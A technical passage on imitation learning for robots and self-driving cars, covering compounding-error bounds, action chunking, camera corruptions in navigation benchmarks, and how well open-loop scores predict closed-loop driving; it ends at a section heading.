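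The limit is much lower if the robot's error rate is ε on the states that it visits itself. Let u be the most that one mistake can cost when the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

This follows from the lemma, since no mistake adds more than u to the total cost. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 3, while the T²ε bound is 100. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. If the expert cannot recover from some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than T²ε. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) warns that recovery within a single step is often a very strong requirement.

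A robot needs a different kind of training to make few errors in the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which lets the partly trained robot act, collects the expert's choice of action for each state the robot reached, adds these choices to the training data and repeats. They tried it on two video games, with a human expert for the racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros.

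### Limits are not forecasts

Both formulas are upper bounds, and they are often very loose. With T = 100 and an error rate of 1% on the expert's states, T²ε is 100, which is already the highest possible cost. If the cost only records whether the task failed, one mistake can add at most 1, and the bound on added failures drops to Tε. That bound is 200% for System A above and 100% for System B. Since a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, neither bound is useful, and they rank the two systems in the wrong order.

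The T²ε formula also allows for a robot that cannot recover once it leaves the expert's path. Real policies have usually learned something that carries over to nearby states. Even if they haven't, measuring the training error differently can remove the dependence on T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses policies that assign a probability to each action and are trained to make the expert's actions as probable as possible. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the paper's upper limit on the difference between the robot's complete runs and the expert's depends on the numbers of demonstrations and candidate policies, with no separate term for run length. Errors therefore do not necessarily accumulate over a long task.

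### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Counting wrong actions makes sense for a robot that can only turn left, turn right or go forward, but not for a continuous steering angle. If a policy steers 3.01 degrees where the expert steered 3.00, the action counts as wrong. A policy that makes an error this small at every step has an ε of 1, even though the car drives well.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured the size of errors instead. They proved that in some control tasks, the robot's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a cap. After 100 steps, that factor is about 130. These tasks look easy because disturbances die away quickly, both when nobody intervenes and when the expert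 is in control.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert, whose way of acting is stable in that world but unstable in the other. The demonstrations don't show which world the robot is in, so any policy that imitates them well will be unstable in one of the two. In a simulation of such a task, doing nothing gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but it beat all of them in the long run because its errors did not accumulate.

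The theorem is about the worst case in a specially built family of tasks. It covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough.

The theorem does not cover action chunking, which many robots already use. In action chunking, a policy chooses several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth in error if the machine is stable when left alone. For unstable machines, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the data includes the expert's recoveries.

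Looking less often can help because each look gives an imperfect policy a chance to react wrongly to a slightly unfamiliar state, although it also lets the policy correct an error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) studies policies that choose an action at every step but base it on an older state. These policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, yet they reduce compounding error exactly as much as chunking does. This casts doubt on the usual explanation that chunking helps by leaving fewer decisions to get wrong. In the paper's analysis, error can grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps when a policy uses only the current state, while chunks of k actions lower the limit to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps and chunks of four, that is about 3,000 instead of a million.

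Chunking also changes which frames matter for a robot with a bad camera. A policy that uses one frame and then carries out eight actions never processes the seven frames in between. It may skip a short streak of bad images or act on a single bad image for eight steps.

### When feedback cancels errors

Suppose a robot is driving towards a television and has drifted sideways off its line. At each step a fraction ρ of the old offset remains, and a new error e is added:

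new offset = ρ × old offset + e

The table shows the offset for three values of ρ. The middle column gives the offset 100 steps after a single 1 cm error. The last column gives the offset after 100 steps with a 1 cm error in the same direction at each step.

| ρ | One error | An error at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (corrects half the offset) | practically 0 | 2 cm |
| 1 (corrects nothing) | 1 cm | 1 m |
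| 1.05 (makes it slightly worse) | 1.3 m | 26 m |

With ρ = 0.5, the robot makes 100 errors and ends up 2 cm off its line. An open-loop test on the same 100 frames would record 100 errors of 1 cm for each of the three robots. Simchowitz and colleagues generalize the first row by proving that if the policy and the machine together are stable in this sense, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the task. A robot can also correct mistakes by moving to get a better view. Late camera images weaken all these corrections because the robot responds to an offset it no longer has.

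It is unclear how often learned policies correct themselves like this. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduces an error into a robot's actions in many individual states and tracks how it changes. The error reliably shrank in few states, and growth was common among states with a clear result. The rate at which the error changed also depended on how long it was tracked, since errors tended to grow at first and then level off. A real robot therefore doesn't have a single ρ.

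Feedback can correct a wrong movement, because the next image shows that the robot is off course. But if the damaged camera makes the television appear 10 cm to the left of where it is in every image, the robot will steer to that false position.

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, found something similar in simulated robot arms whose policies received an object's position as coordinates instead of images. Malili trained some policies with random errors of 6, 12 or 24 mm in the coordinates, a common way to make a policy more robust. Malili then slightly shifted the coordinates in states from human demonstrations and measured how much the actions changed. On a task with a drink can, diffusion policies trained with 12 mm errors reacted only about a quarter as strongly as those trained on exact coordinates, so on recorded data they seemed well protected against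 false readings.

The protection did not last once the policies controlled the arms. Malili shifted the coordinates by a constant 10 mm for whole episodes. All 15 policies that could be properly tested followed the false position more closely than the recorded data had suggested, and eight followed it almost completely. The policies had probably learned to use the arm's position as a clue to where the object is, because people move the arm towards the object when they demonstrate a task. When a policy controls the arm, however, the arm's position reflects only the policy's earlier estimate of where the object was.

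Errors that changed at every step partly averaged out, even in policies trained on exact coordinates, much like System A's scattered wrong frames. But the diffusion policies that had reacted least to shifted coordinates were the worst at the task. Even when given exact coordinates, diffusion policies' success rate with the can fell from 100% after ordinary training to 88%, 65% and 22% as the training errors grew. Malili trained only two copies of each policy, all in simulation, and policies that use camera images may behave differently.

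### Three measurements that separate the causes

When a blurred camera makes a robot fail more often, the blur may be causing more mistakes in the same situations, leading the robot into harder situations, or making each mistake more costly. Three measurements can tell these apart:

1. **Recorded-frame error.** The tester runs an open-loop test on blurred recordings of the expert and counts how often the policy's action differs from the expert's.
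2. **Own-run error.** The policy does the task with the blurred camera, and the tester saves every state it reaches. The expert then says what it would have done in each one, and the tester again counts the differences.
3. **Failure rate.** The tester counts how many of the policy's own runs fail.

The tester should also do all three without the blur, since the policy makes some mistakes anyway. Here are some invented results for runs of 100 steps, with an expert that never fails:

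| | Clear camera | Blurred camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded-frame error | 2% | 5% |
| Own-run error | 3% | 12% |
| Failure rate | 6% | 42% |

On recorded frames, the blur adds 3 points of error. The situations are identical with and without the blur, so this increase is its direct effect, the only part a corrupted-image benchmark could measure.

With the blurred camera, the error rises from 5% on the recorded frames to 12% on the robot's own runs. The blur and the scoring are the same in both, so the extra 7 percentage points come from the situations the robot's actions led to. With a clear camera, the difference is only 1 percentage point. The difference could also be negative if the robot tends to move to places where the television is easy to see.

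The tester measures the average harm of a mistake by dividing the points of failure by the number of mistakes per run. With the blurred camera, an own-run error of 12% means 12 mistakes per run, so 42 points of failure come to 3.5 points per mistake. With the clear camera, the figure is 6 ÷ 3, or 2 points. According to the lemma, this quotient is exactly how much a mistake raises the failure rate on average when the expert takes over afterwards. The blur has therefore also made the average mistake more harmful, perhaps because more mistakes happen in doorways. For continuous actions, the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a mistake, and the result is only a rough guide.

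The own-run error is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to judge the correct action in thousands of states that no expert would have reached. In a simulator, a planning program with a map can make these judgements. Anyone who trains a robot with DAgger already collects them.

Guan and colleagues point out that an expert with full information can also be a poor teacher for a robot with limited sensors. If a robot sensibly stops in fog to take a second look, the stop counts as a mistake because an expert with a clear view would have driven on. Dividing failures by mistakes helps here, because a harmless stop adds a mistake without adding a failure and so lowers the ratio.

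Guan and colleagues give four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores for self-driving cars disagree. Two are the different situations and the penalties for equally good actions. The third is that a recording usually leaves out how other road users would react and whether the car would break a rule. The fourth is that closed-loop results depend on the car's controller, the simulator's physics and chance. The three measurements don't separate the controller's effect from the policy's, so a tester who suspects the controller has to change it and run the same policy again.

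Error on recorded frames often indicates which policy is better. *WorldToken* tested 50 policies and found that those with lower error on recorded actions generally succeeded more often, though not always. Cowling found an exception in 930 attempts by a real robot arm to pick up a ball, with no corruption added to the images. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower recorded-frame error tended to succeed less often (a rank correlation of 0.90 between error and success). Of these, the policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position.

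Part of the reversal arose because Cowling had to score some policies over longer stretches of action than others. But Cowling scored SmolVLA and π0.5 over the same length, and their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11. SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Among attempts in which the arm started to move, the rates were 71% and 73%, so nearly all of the difference came from SmolVLA failing to start. The recordings could not show this because the people who made them always moved the arm. The own-run error would have shown it, since an expert who saw the arm still at rest after ten seconds would disagree with the policy on every frame.

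## The same image damage in classification, navigation and steering

Comparing the two kinds of test directly requires using the same corruptions in both, and preferably the same network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made the first such comparison with ROBUSTNAV. Their simulated robot processes camera images with a ResNet-18 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They kept this network fixed while training the rest of the policy to navigate, so they could test the same ResNet-18 on damaged photographs and on damaged views of an apartment.

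### One network, two tests

The robot had two tasks. In ObjectNav, it had to find an object of a given type, such as a television. In PointNav, it had to stop within 20 centimetres of a given spot, while a position sensor continuously supplied the distance and direction to that spot. The policies learned by trial and error on clean images in 60 simulated apartments. They were then tested in 15 other apartments, with 1,100 PointNav episodes and 1,095 ObjectNav episodes for each corruption.

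Speckle noise, spatter, motion blur and defocus blur come from Hendrycks and Dietterich. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added low light, a cracked lens and a field of view narrowed from 79 degrees to 39.5. The results below use severity 5 for all of these except the cracked lens and the narrow view, which have no severity levels. Some robots also had a depth sensor, which measures distance and stayed undamaged. All results are percentages.

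| | ImageNet accuracy | PointNav success | PointNav with depth | ObjectNav success | ObjectNav with depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 69.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| Cracked lens | 57.7 | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| Narrow view | 45.4 | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Low light | 35.8 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Spatter | 19.7 | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 | 21.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.1 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
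| Defocus blur | 9.4 | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| Speckle noise | 7.8 | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 18.6 |

Speckle noise reduces the classifier's accuracy more than any other corruption, but the PointNav robot still reaches its goal in two thirds of episodes under it. With spatter, the classifier is more than twice as accurate as with speckle noise, but the robot succeeds only half as often. Motion blur severely reduces the classifier's accuracy but barely affects PointNav.

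PointNav needs less information from the image than classification does. The robot is given the goal's location and needs the camera mainly to get around furniture. A blurred sofa is hard to classify but still recognizable as an obstacle.

ObjectNav also requires recognition, and the robot often does worse than the classifier. With a cracked lens, the classifier retains 83% of its clean accuracy, while the ObjectNav robot retains only 23% of its clean success rate, even though it can move and look again.

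### How far the two rankings agree

A rank correlation puts a number on the agreement: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The formula for n corruptions, where d is the difference between a corruption's places in the two rankings, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

The classifier's ranking of these seven corruptions barely predicted the robot's. For ImageNet and PointNav without depth, the differences in rank are 2, 4, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 2, in the order of the table. Their squares sum to 54, so ρ = 1 − 324 ÷ 336, or about 0.04. For ObjectNav without depth, the squares sum to 44 and ρ is about 0.21. Both correlations are this reference's own calculations from the published results.

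With only seven corruptions, however, values near zero do not rule out a moderate relationship. Even two unrelated rankings of seven items produce a correlation of at least 0.79, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The correlations also depend heavily on individual corruptions. Leaving out the narrow view raises the PointNav correlation to 0.31, and leaving out spatter as well raises it to 0.60. For ObjectNav, some success rates are so close that chance can reorder them. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged three evaluation runs, spatter and the cracked lens swapped ranks, which lowers the correlation from 0.21 to 0.11.

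The narrow view is also the least comparable of the seven. A photograph can't be retaken with a different lens, so the classifier got only the middle of each picture. Photographers tend to put their subject there, but a robot needs the edges of its view to avoid hitting a door frame.

A further test makes it less likely that the difference between ImageNet photographs and rendered apartments explains the whole disagreement. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, on images from the same family of simulated homes. Its detection score fell from 62.9 to 8.0 with spatter and to 6.6 in low light. Low light was therefore slightly worse than spatter for the detector, but much less harmful for the PointNav robot, which succeeded in 94.4% of episodes in low light and 33.6% with spatter.

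They also tested Occupancy Anticipation, a very different navigation system that builds a map as it moves and won a contest in 2020. Using only a camera, it succeeded in 88.9% of episodes with clean images, 63.3% in low light and 47.5% with spatter. This supports the finding that spatter hurts navigation to a point more than low light does, though both systems had trained on clean images.

In one column of the table, ObjectNav with depth, the six corruptions other than the narrow view rank in the same order as on ImageNet, although speckle noise and defocus blur are practically tied in the three-run averages. The depth sensor may handle obstacle avoidance, leaving the camera mainly to recognise the target, which is much closer to what a classifier does. If so, a classification score is more useful for a robot whose camera is needed only for recognition.

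### What the robot did wrong

Navigation episodes also provide information that a classification test can't. With damaged images, the robot bumped into things more often and did not get as close to the target. Many successful episodes were also longer. Under motion blur, PointNav success fell by only 3 points, but a score that also penalises detours fell by 10, from 83.1 to 73.4. Occupancy Anticipation took an average of 728 steps per episode with spatter, compared with 241 on clean images.

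In ObjectNav, the robot also has to decide when it has arrived. With blurred or noisy images, it more often stopped too early or carried on when the target was in view and close enough. To measure the effect of these errors, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had the simulator end each episode as soon as the robot met the conditions for success. This raised the success rate by 7.1 points with clean images, and by 13.9 points, from 4.6%, with defocus blur and wheels that drifted to one side. So in about three quarters of the successes counted this way with blur and drift, the robot had reached the target but failed to stop there. Some of those arrivals were probably luck, since the automatic stop also counts a success when the robot wanders past the target without recognising it.

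Depth protected the PointNav robot almost completely. In five of the seven conditions, the robot did at least as well as with clean images, probably because it had learned to rely very little on the colour camera. But depth did not help the ObjectNav robot with a narrow view, which succeeded in about 10% of episodes with or without it.

Much of the harm came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information. After about 166,000 extra training steps with the same corruption, PointNav success rose from 33.6% to 91.8% with spatter and from 75.9% to 97.2% with defocus blur. The extra training used the test apartments, so the robot may also have learned their layouts, although it had rarely failed there with clean images. General-purpose training methods were less reliable. Randomly cropping, shifting and recolouring the training images raised success with a narrow view from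 42.5% to 71.7%, but lowered it with spatter from 33.6% to 23.9%.

### Newer navigation systems

Five years later, *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer systems, several built on large vision-language models. Four look for objects and three follow written directions. The tests covered eight corruptions of the colour image and four of the depth measurements, mostly at medium strength.

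The results confirm that depth helps when the colour image fails. When some camera frames went completely black, the success rates of the three systems that use only a colour camera fell by 22% to 27%. Of two systems that also use depth, one fell by 15% and the other did not fall at all. The ranking of corruptions, however, differs from ROBUSTNAV's. Spatter, the worst image corruption in PointNav, was among the milder ones here. Spatter, defocus blur and lens flare reduced success by only 6% to 7% on average. The systems, tasks and corruption strengths all differ from ROBUSTNAV's, so it is unclear which difference explains the change in ranking.

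Jiang and colleagues also damaged the depth measurements, which ROBUSTNAV had left clean. Random noise in the depth readings cut the success rates of two object-finding systems, L3MVN and VLFM, from 50% to 2% and from 50% to 0%, respectively. Yet VLFM had been the most robust of the seven systems to damaged colour images, with an average retention of 94%. The success rate of a third system, WMNav, fell only from 55% to 49%, because it uses depth only to place things in space and chooses its route from colour images. A second sensor therefore protects a robot only if the policy still works when that sensor fails.

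Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small trial on a real robot. With clean images, a camera-only system and one that also uses depth both reached the goal in 25 steps. The camera-only system failed in noisy low light and with blacked-out frames, while the system with depth reached the goal in 50 and 52 steps respectively. The paper reports one step count per condition, so the trial is more an illustration than a measurement. It also didn't test a classifier on the same corruptions, so the results can't confirm or overturn the low rank correlations in ROBUSTNAV.

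### Twenty-one networks at the wheel

All these results compare types of image damage rather than vision networks. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) trained 21 architectures to steer a car by imitating a human driver. They used about five hours of recordings from a real car and a simulator that generates new views from such recordings as the simulated car moves. The car travelled at constant speed, and leaving the road counted as a crash.

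Training used summer and winter recordings. Each network then drove 200 times in each of five conditions:

| | Seen in training? | Crash rate, best to worst network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | yes | 0% |
| Winter | yes | 0% |
| Autumn | no | 0% to 32% |
| Spring | no | 12% to 36% |
| Night | no | 16% to 67% |

In summer and winter, no network crashed in any of its 400 runs, so we can't use these two conditions to rank the networks. The training had included examples of recovering from a bad angle on the road, which probably helped the networks correct small errors before they grew.

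The networks differ widely at night, but their ranking there is a poor guide to their ranking in other conditions. FNet-S had the most crashes in spring (71) and the third fewest at night (54). Across the 21 networks, the rank correlation between crashes at night and in spring is about 0.12, and between night and autumn about 0.26. Both correlations are this reference's own calculations from the published counts. A network that copes well with one unfamiliar condition may cope badly with another, so calling it "robust" makes little sense without naming the condition.

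Lechner and colleagues conclude that architecture matters little and varied training data matter more. Their night results only partly fit this conclusion. The larger of two gMLP networks crashed in 16% of night runs and the smaller in 62%, a gap far too big to come from chance in 200 runs. However, the crash counts apparently come from one trained network per architecture, and retraining an architecture from a different random start might change its crash rate considerably.

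This experiment's offline measure was validation loss, which is how far a network's steering differed from the human's on recordings held back from training. Nobody scored the 21 networks on corrupted images, although the experiment is sometimes taken as evidence about image benchmarks. The best losses all lay in a narrow range, from about 0.2 to 0.3, while overall crash rates ran from 9% to 24%. Networks with similar scores on familiar recordings can therefore behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, but the experiment doesn't show whether a corrupted-image benchmark would have distinguished them. Night driving is also less controlled than a corruption, because the night recordings are separate drives, not darkened copies of the daytime ones.

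In a second experiment, Lechner and colleagues trained the same 21 architectures to play arcade games by imitating an expert program, then tested them on four of the games with artificially blurred, brightened, darkened, noisy or partly covered screens. In the game Q*bert, their average scores ranged from about 12,100 to 13,200 points on the normal screen and from about 5,700 to 9,200 on damaged screens. FNet-S, the network with the worst record in spring driving, scored highest on the damaged screens.

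### Looking for a static measure that predicts success

Running robots is slow, so a quick measurement that identified the best vision network in advance would be useful. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) looked for one. They took 15 vision models pretrained on large collections of images or video and trained simulated robot arms to use them in ten tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They then changed the lighting or the surface textures, or added up to nine distracting objects. These changes were made to the scene rather than to the camera image, and the arm's task stayed the same.

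Among vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of success after these changes. Shape bias, the tendency to recognise things by shape instead of texture, was also a poor predictor for these models, although it looked promising among the ResNets. Success in the unchanged scene was a somewhat better predictor but had striking exceptions, including one model whose average success rate fell from 39.9% to 6.6%.

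Among vision transformers, the best predictor of success in changed scenes was how well a model picks out objects without being trained to. A vision transformer weights some patches of an image more heavily, and in some models those patches cover an object quite neatly. Burns and colleagues measured this by dividing the area shared by the heavily weighted patches and the object by the total area the two cover. Models with higher scores tended to succeed more often, even when the scene contained many distracting objects.

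A check on a real robot arm used one model that scored well on the overlap measure and one built for robot control. The first picked up a screwdriver in four of ten attempts and the second in none. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

Later work has not found the overlap result to hold generally. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine pretrained models in four simulated settings. It also proposed a new measure, state prediction, which is how accurately a simple readout from the model can recover the objects' positions, shapes and materials, the lighting, and the robot's pose. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the robots' success rates.

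| | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | State prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaWorld | 0.59 | −0.27 | 0.69 |
| RoboCasa | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | −0.66 | −0.48 | 0.87 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Segmentation, the ability to outline objects, helped only in RoboCasa, where the robot has to locate household objects precisely. This shows that a higher score on a measure can go with better performance in one simulator and worse performance in another. It does not refute Burns and colleagues, who were predicting success after a visual change, mainly among vision transformers.

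State prediction did well in all four settings, but related measures were less consistent in a larger comparison. *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) connected 20 pretrained models to the same two-armed robot policy and tested them in two sets of twelve tasks. Models that gave a more accurate readout of the robot's pose tended to succeed more often, but the rank correlations were moderate, between 0.39 and 0.62 in magnitude among the pure vision models. ImageNet accuracy had rank correlations with success of only 0.07 and 0.38. DINOv3 outlines objects better than DINOv2 in a standard image test, but robots using it succeeded 19 to 22 percentage points less often in one of the two sets.

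The most useful measure in that set was how well a robot's movement between two images can be inferred from a model's output. The five models that scored best on it included one whose success rate was within half a point of the highest. In the other set of tasks, choosing five models this way did worse than choosing five at random. Liang and colleagues conclude that no such measure can yet replace running the robot.

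None of these three comparisons included accuracy on corrupted images as a candidate measure, so whether improving mCE improves a robot's performance remains largely untested. Success under good conditions can also be a poor guide to robustness. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. OpenPI ranked below several of the others on the normal tasks but had the highest average success rate, 85.3%, when the testers changed conditions such as the camera position, the lighting or the robot.

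Another approach examines the policy's own vision network instead of using general image tests. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) measures how much a change of robot or camera alters that network's output. For four policies, the more a change altered the output for the wrist camera, the more the success rate tended to fall. A fifth policy, OpenVLA, has no wrist camera, and the same measurement on its only view had almost no correlation with the loss of success. The rank correlation was 0.02 over 31 setups, although success dropped in 29 of them. The method also missed failures in which the robot's hardware behaved differently but looked the same.

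## Predicting driving performance from recorded data

Testing a driving system in closed loop is slow, even in a simulator. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed about three days to test one system on 36 routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Once the frames were recorded, computing the system's open-loop scores took about four minutes. If those scores ranked systems in the same order as closed-loop tests do, developers could skip most of the driving. Researchers have looked for such a score for years, nearly always with undamaged images.

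### Similar errors, different driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA by imitating an expert program. They measured each network's steering error on recordings of the expert, then let it attempt 25 trips. For the main comparison, the recordings and trips were set in a town and weather new to the networks.

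With images from the front camera only, Codevilla and colleagues reported a correlation of just 0.39 (omitting the minus sign) between squared steering error and the share of trips completed. They used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. They also excluded the half of the networks with the largest errors, and a narrower range of errors usually lowers the correlation.

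Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip. The second network usually crashed because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A single large error in a bend can cause a crash while barely changing the average error over thousands of frames.

The score predicted driving performance better when the recordings were changed. When the expert's steering included deliberate disturbances, the correlation rose to 0.54. With two more cameras, pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, it reached 0.77. The side cameras show roughly the view from a car that has turned off course, so the recordings include some situations an imperfect driver gets into. Changing only the error formula helped less. The best formula, which classified steering as left, straight or right and counted wrong choices, gave a correlation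 of 0.65.

### A good score without a camera

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can do well on a popular open-loop test without camera images. The test uses the nuScenes recordings and measures path error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The paper's small network, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, plus a navigation command. Its path error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two well-known systems that also use cameras.

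One reason is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so continuing straight is usually right. The car's motion also reveals what the human driver is doing. If the driver has started braking for a red light, the falling speed strongly suggests that the car will stop. In a closed loop, the speed depends on the model's own earlier decisions, so it no longer reveals what a human driver is doing. Malili's robot arms probably relied on their own position in a similar way.

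Path error also misses some dangerous plans. Li and colleagues found that the planned path crossed the edge of the road in 2.93% of cases for Ego-MLP and 1.59% for UniAD. The released version of UniAD has an optional last step that moves the path away from other road users. This step lowers the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raises the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

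### When open-loop and closed-loop scores conflict

In some tests, the systems with the best open-loop scores are among the worst drivers. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports this result on nuPlan, a benchmark that turns recordings of real traffic into 15-second simulations. nuPlan gives the planners a detailed map and the true positions of other road users, so the results concern planning, not vision. The open-loop and closed-loop scores both run from 0 to 100, and the other cars in this closed-loop test react to the planner's car.

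| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IDM, a fixed rule for following the lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small learned network | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, a combination of the last two | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Hybrid adds a learned network to PDM-Closed. The network changes only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller never uses, so it doubles the open-loop score without changing the driving. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged one open-loop and two closed-loop scores.

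The organisers' paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), notes that the simulated traffic follows a rule similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. This can't explain all of IDM's lead, because IDM still scores 76 and PDM-Open 50 when the other cars repeat their recorded movements.

### Scoring the consequences of a short plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that scores a plan by its consequences instead of its distance from the human driver's path. According to *BLUE* (2026), the system receives real sensor data from one moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The test is still open-loop because the system never receives the sensor data that following its plan would produce.

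*DriveDPO* (2025) gives the formula for the overall score, called PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

Each part runs from 0 to 1:

- NC is for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault. If another vehicle hits the car while it is standing still, for example, the collision doesn't count.
- DAC is for staying on the drivable area.
- EP is for progress, which the benchmark measures relative to the path of a rule-based planner, according to *FlowR2A* (2026).
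- TTC is for keeping enough time in hand before a possible collision.
- C is for comfort.

If a safe, comfortable plan makes 80% of the full progress, its score is (4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or 0.92. If the same plan leaves the road, DAC is 0, which makes the whole score 0. A safe, comfortable plan that makes no progress still gets 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58.

A later version, NAVSIM v2, adds scenes in which the car starts slightly shifted or rotated. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that these scenes are meant to bring the benchmark closer to closed-loop tests. Like Codevilla and colleagues' side cameras, they test the system away from the human's path.

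### Scoring a whole drive

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, with 220 short routes and 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its main result is the Driving Score. For each route, the tester takes the percentage completed and multiplies it by a penalty factor for every infraction:

Driving Score = mean over routes of (percentage completed × p₁ × p₂ × …)

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes a route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 points. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time and without a violation.

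The scoring rules have two versions. Under the CARLA v2 rules, each instance of driving too slowly also multiplies the score by 0.7. Bench2Drive's own rules keep speed as a separate metric and allow more time. The driving system Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the CARLA v2 rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's, so scores are comparable only under the same version.

### Path error and NAVSIM as predictors

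Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results to see which open-loop scores correlate with Driving Score. Across seven systems under the CARLA v2 rules, they reported a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and Driving Score. A perfect predictor would get −1, since lower error is better. The values in their table give only about −0.14, and without TCP, the weakest system, the correlation becomes +0.37, so systems with larger errors tended to drive better. These numbers are imprecise because there are so few systems, but they give no reason to trust path error.

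The NAVSIM score did much better. For eight systems under Bench2Drive's rules, its rank correlation with the Driving Score was 0.90:

| System | NAVSIM score | Progress (EP) | Driving Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
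| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The two correlations come from different sets of systems, but both sets include UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt. Ranking these three by NAVSIM score gives the right order, while ranking them by path error gives the reverse.

Much of the 0.90 correlation comes from the gap between weak and strong systems. Among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.60, and two unrelated rankings of five items agree at least that well more than one time in six. So the NAVSIM score can probably identify poor systems, but there is little evidence that it can pick the best of several good ones.

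Of the individual parts, progress had the highest rank correlation with the Driving Score, at 0.83, and collision avoidance had the lowest, at 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which leaves very little difference to compare, so the low correlation doesn't show that collisions matter little.

Wang and colleagues did not run any of these systems themselves. They tried to match the configurations used in the two benchmarks, but acknowledge that the networks or training data may differ. Most of the published Driving Scores seem to come from a single run, and the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs.

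### Why SafeDrive fell behind

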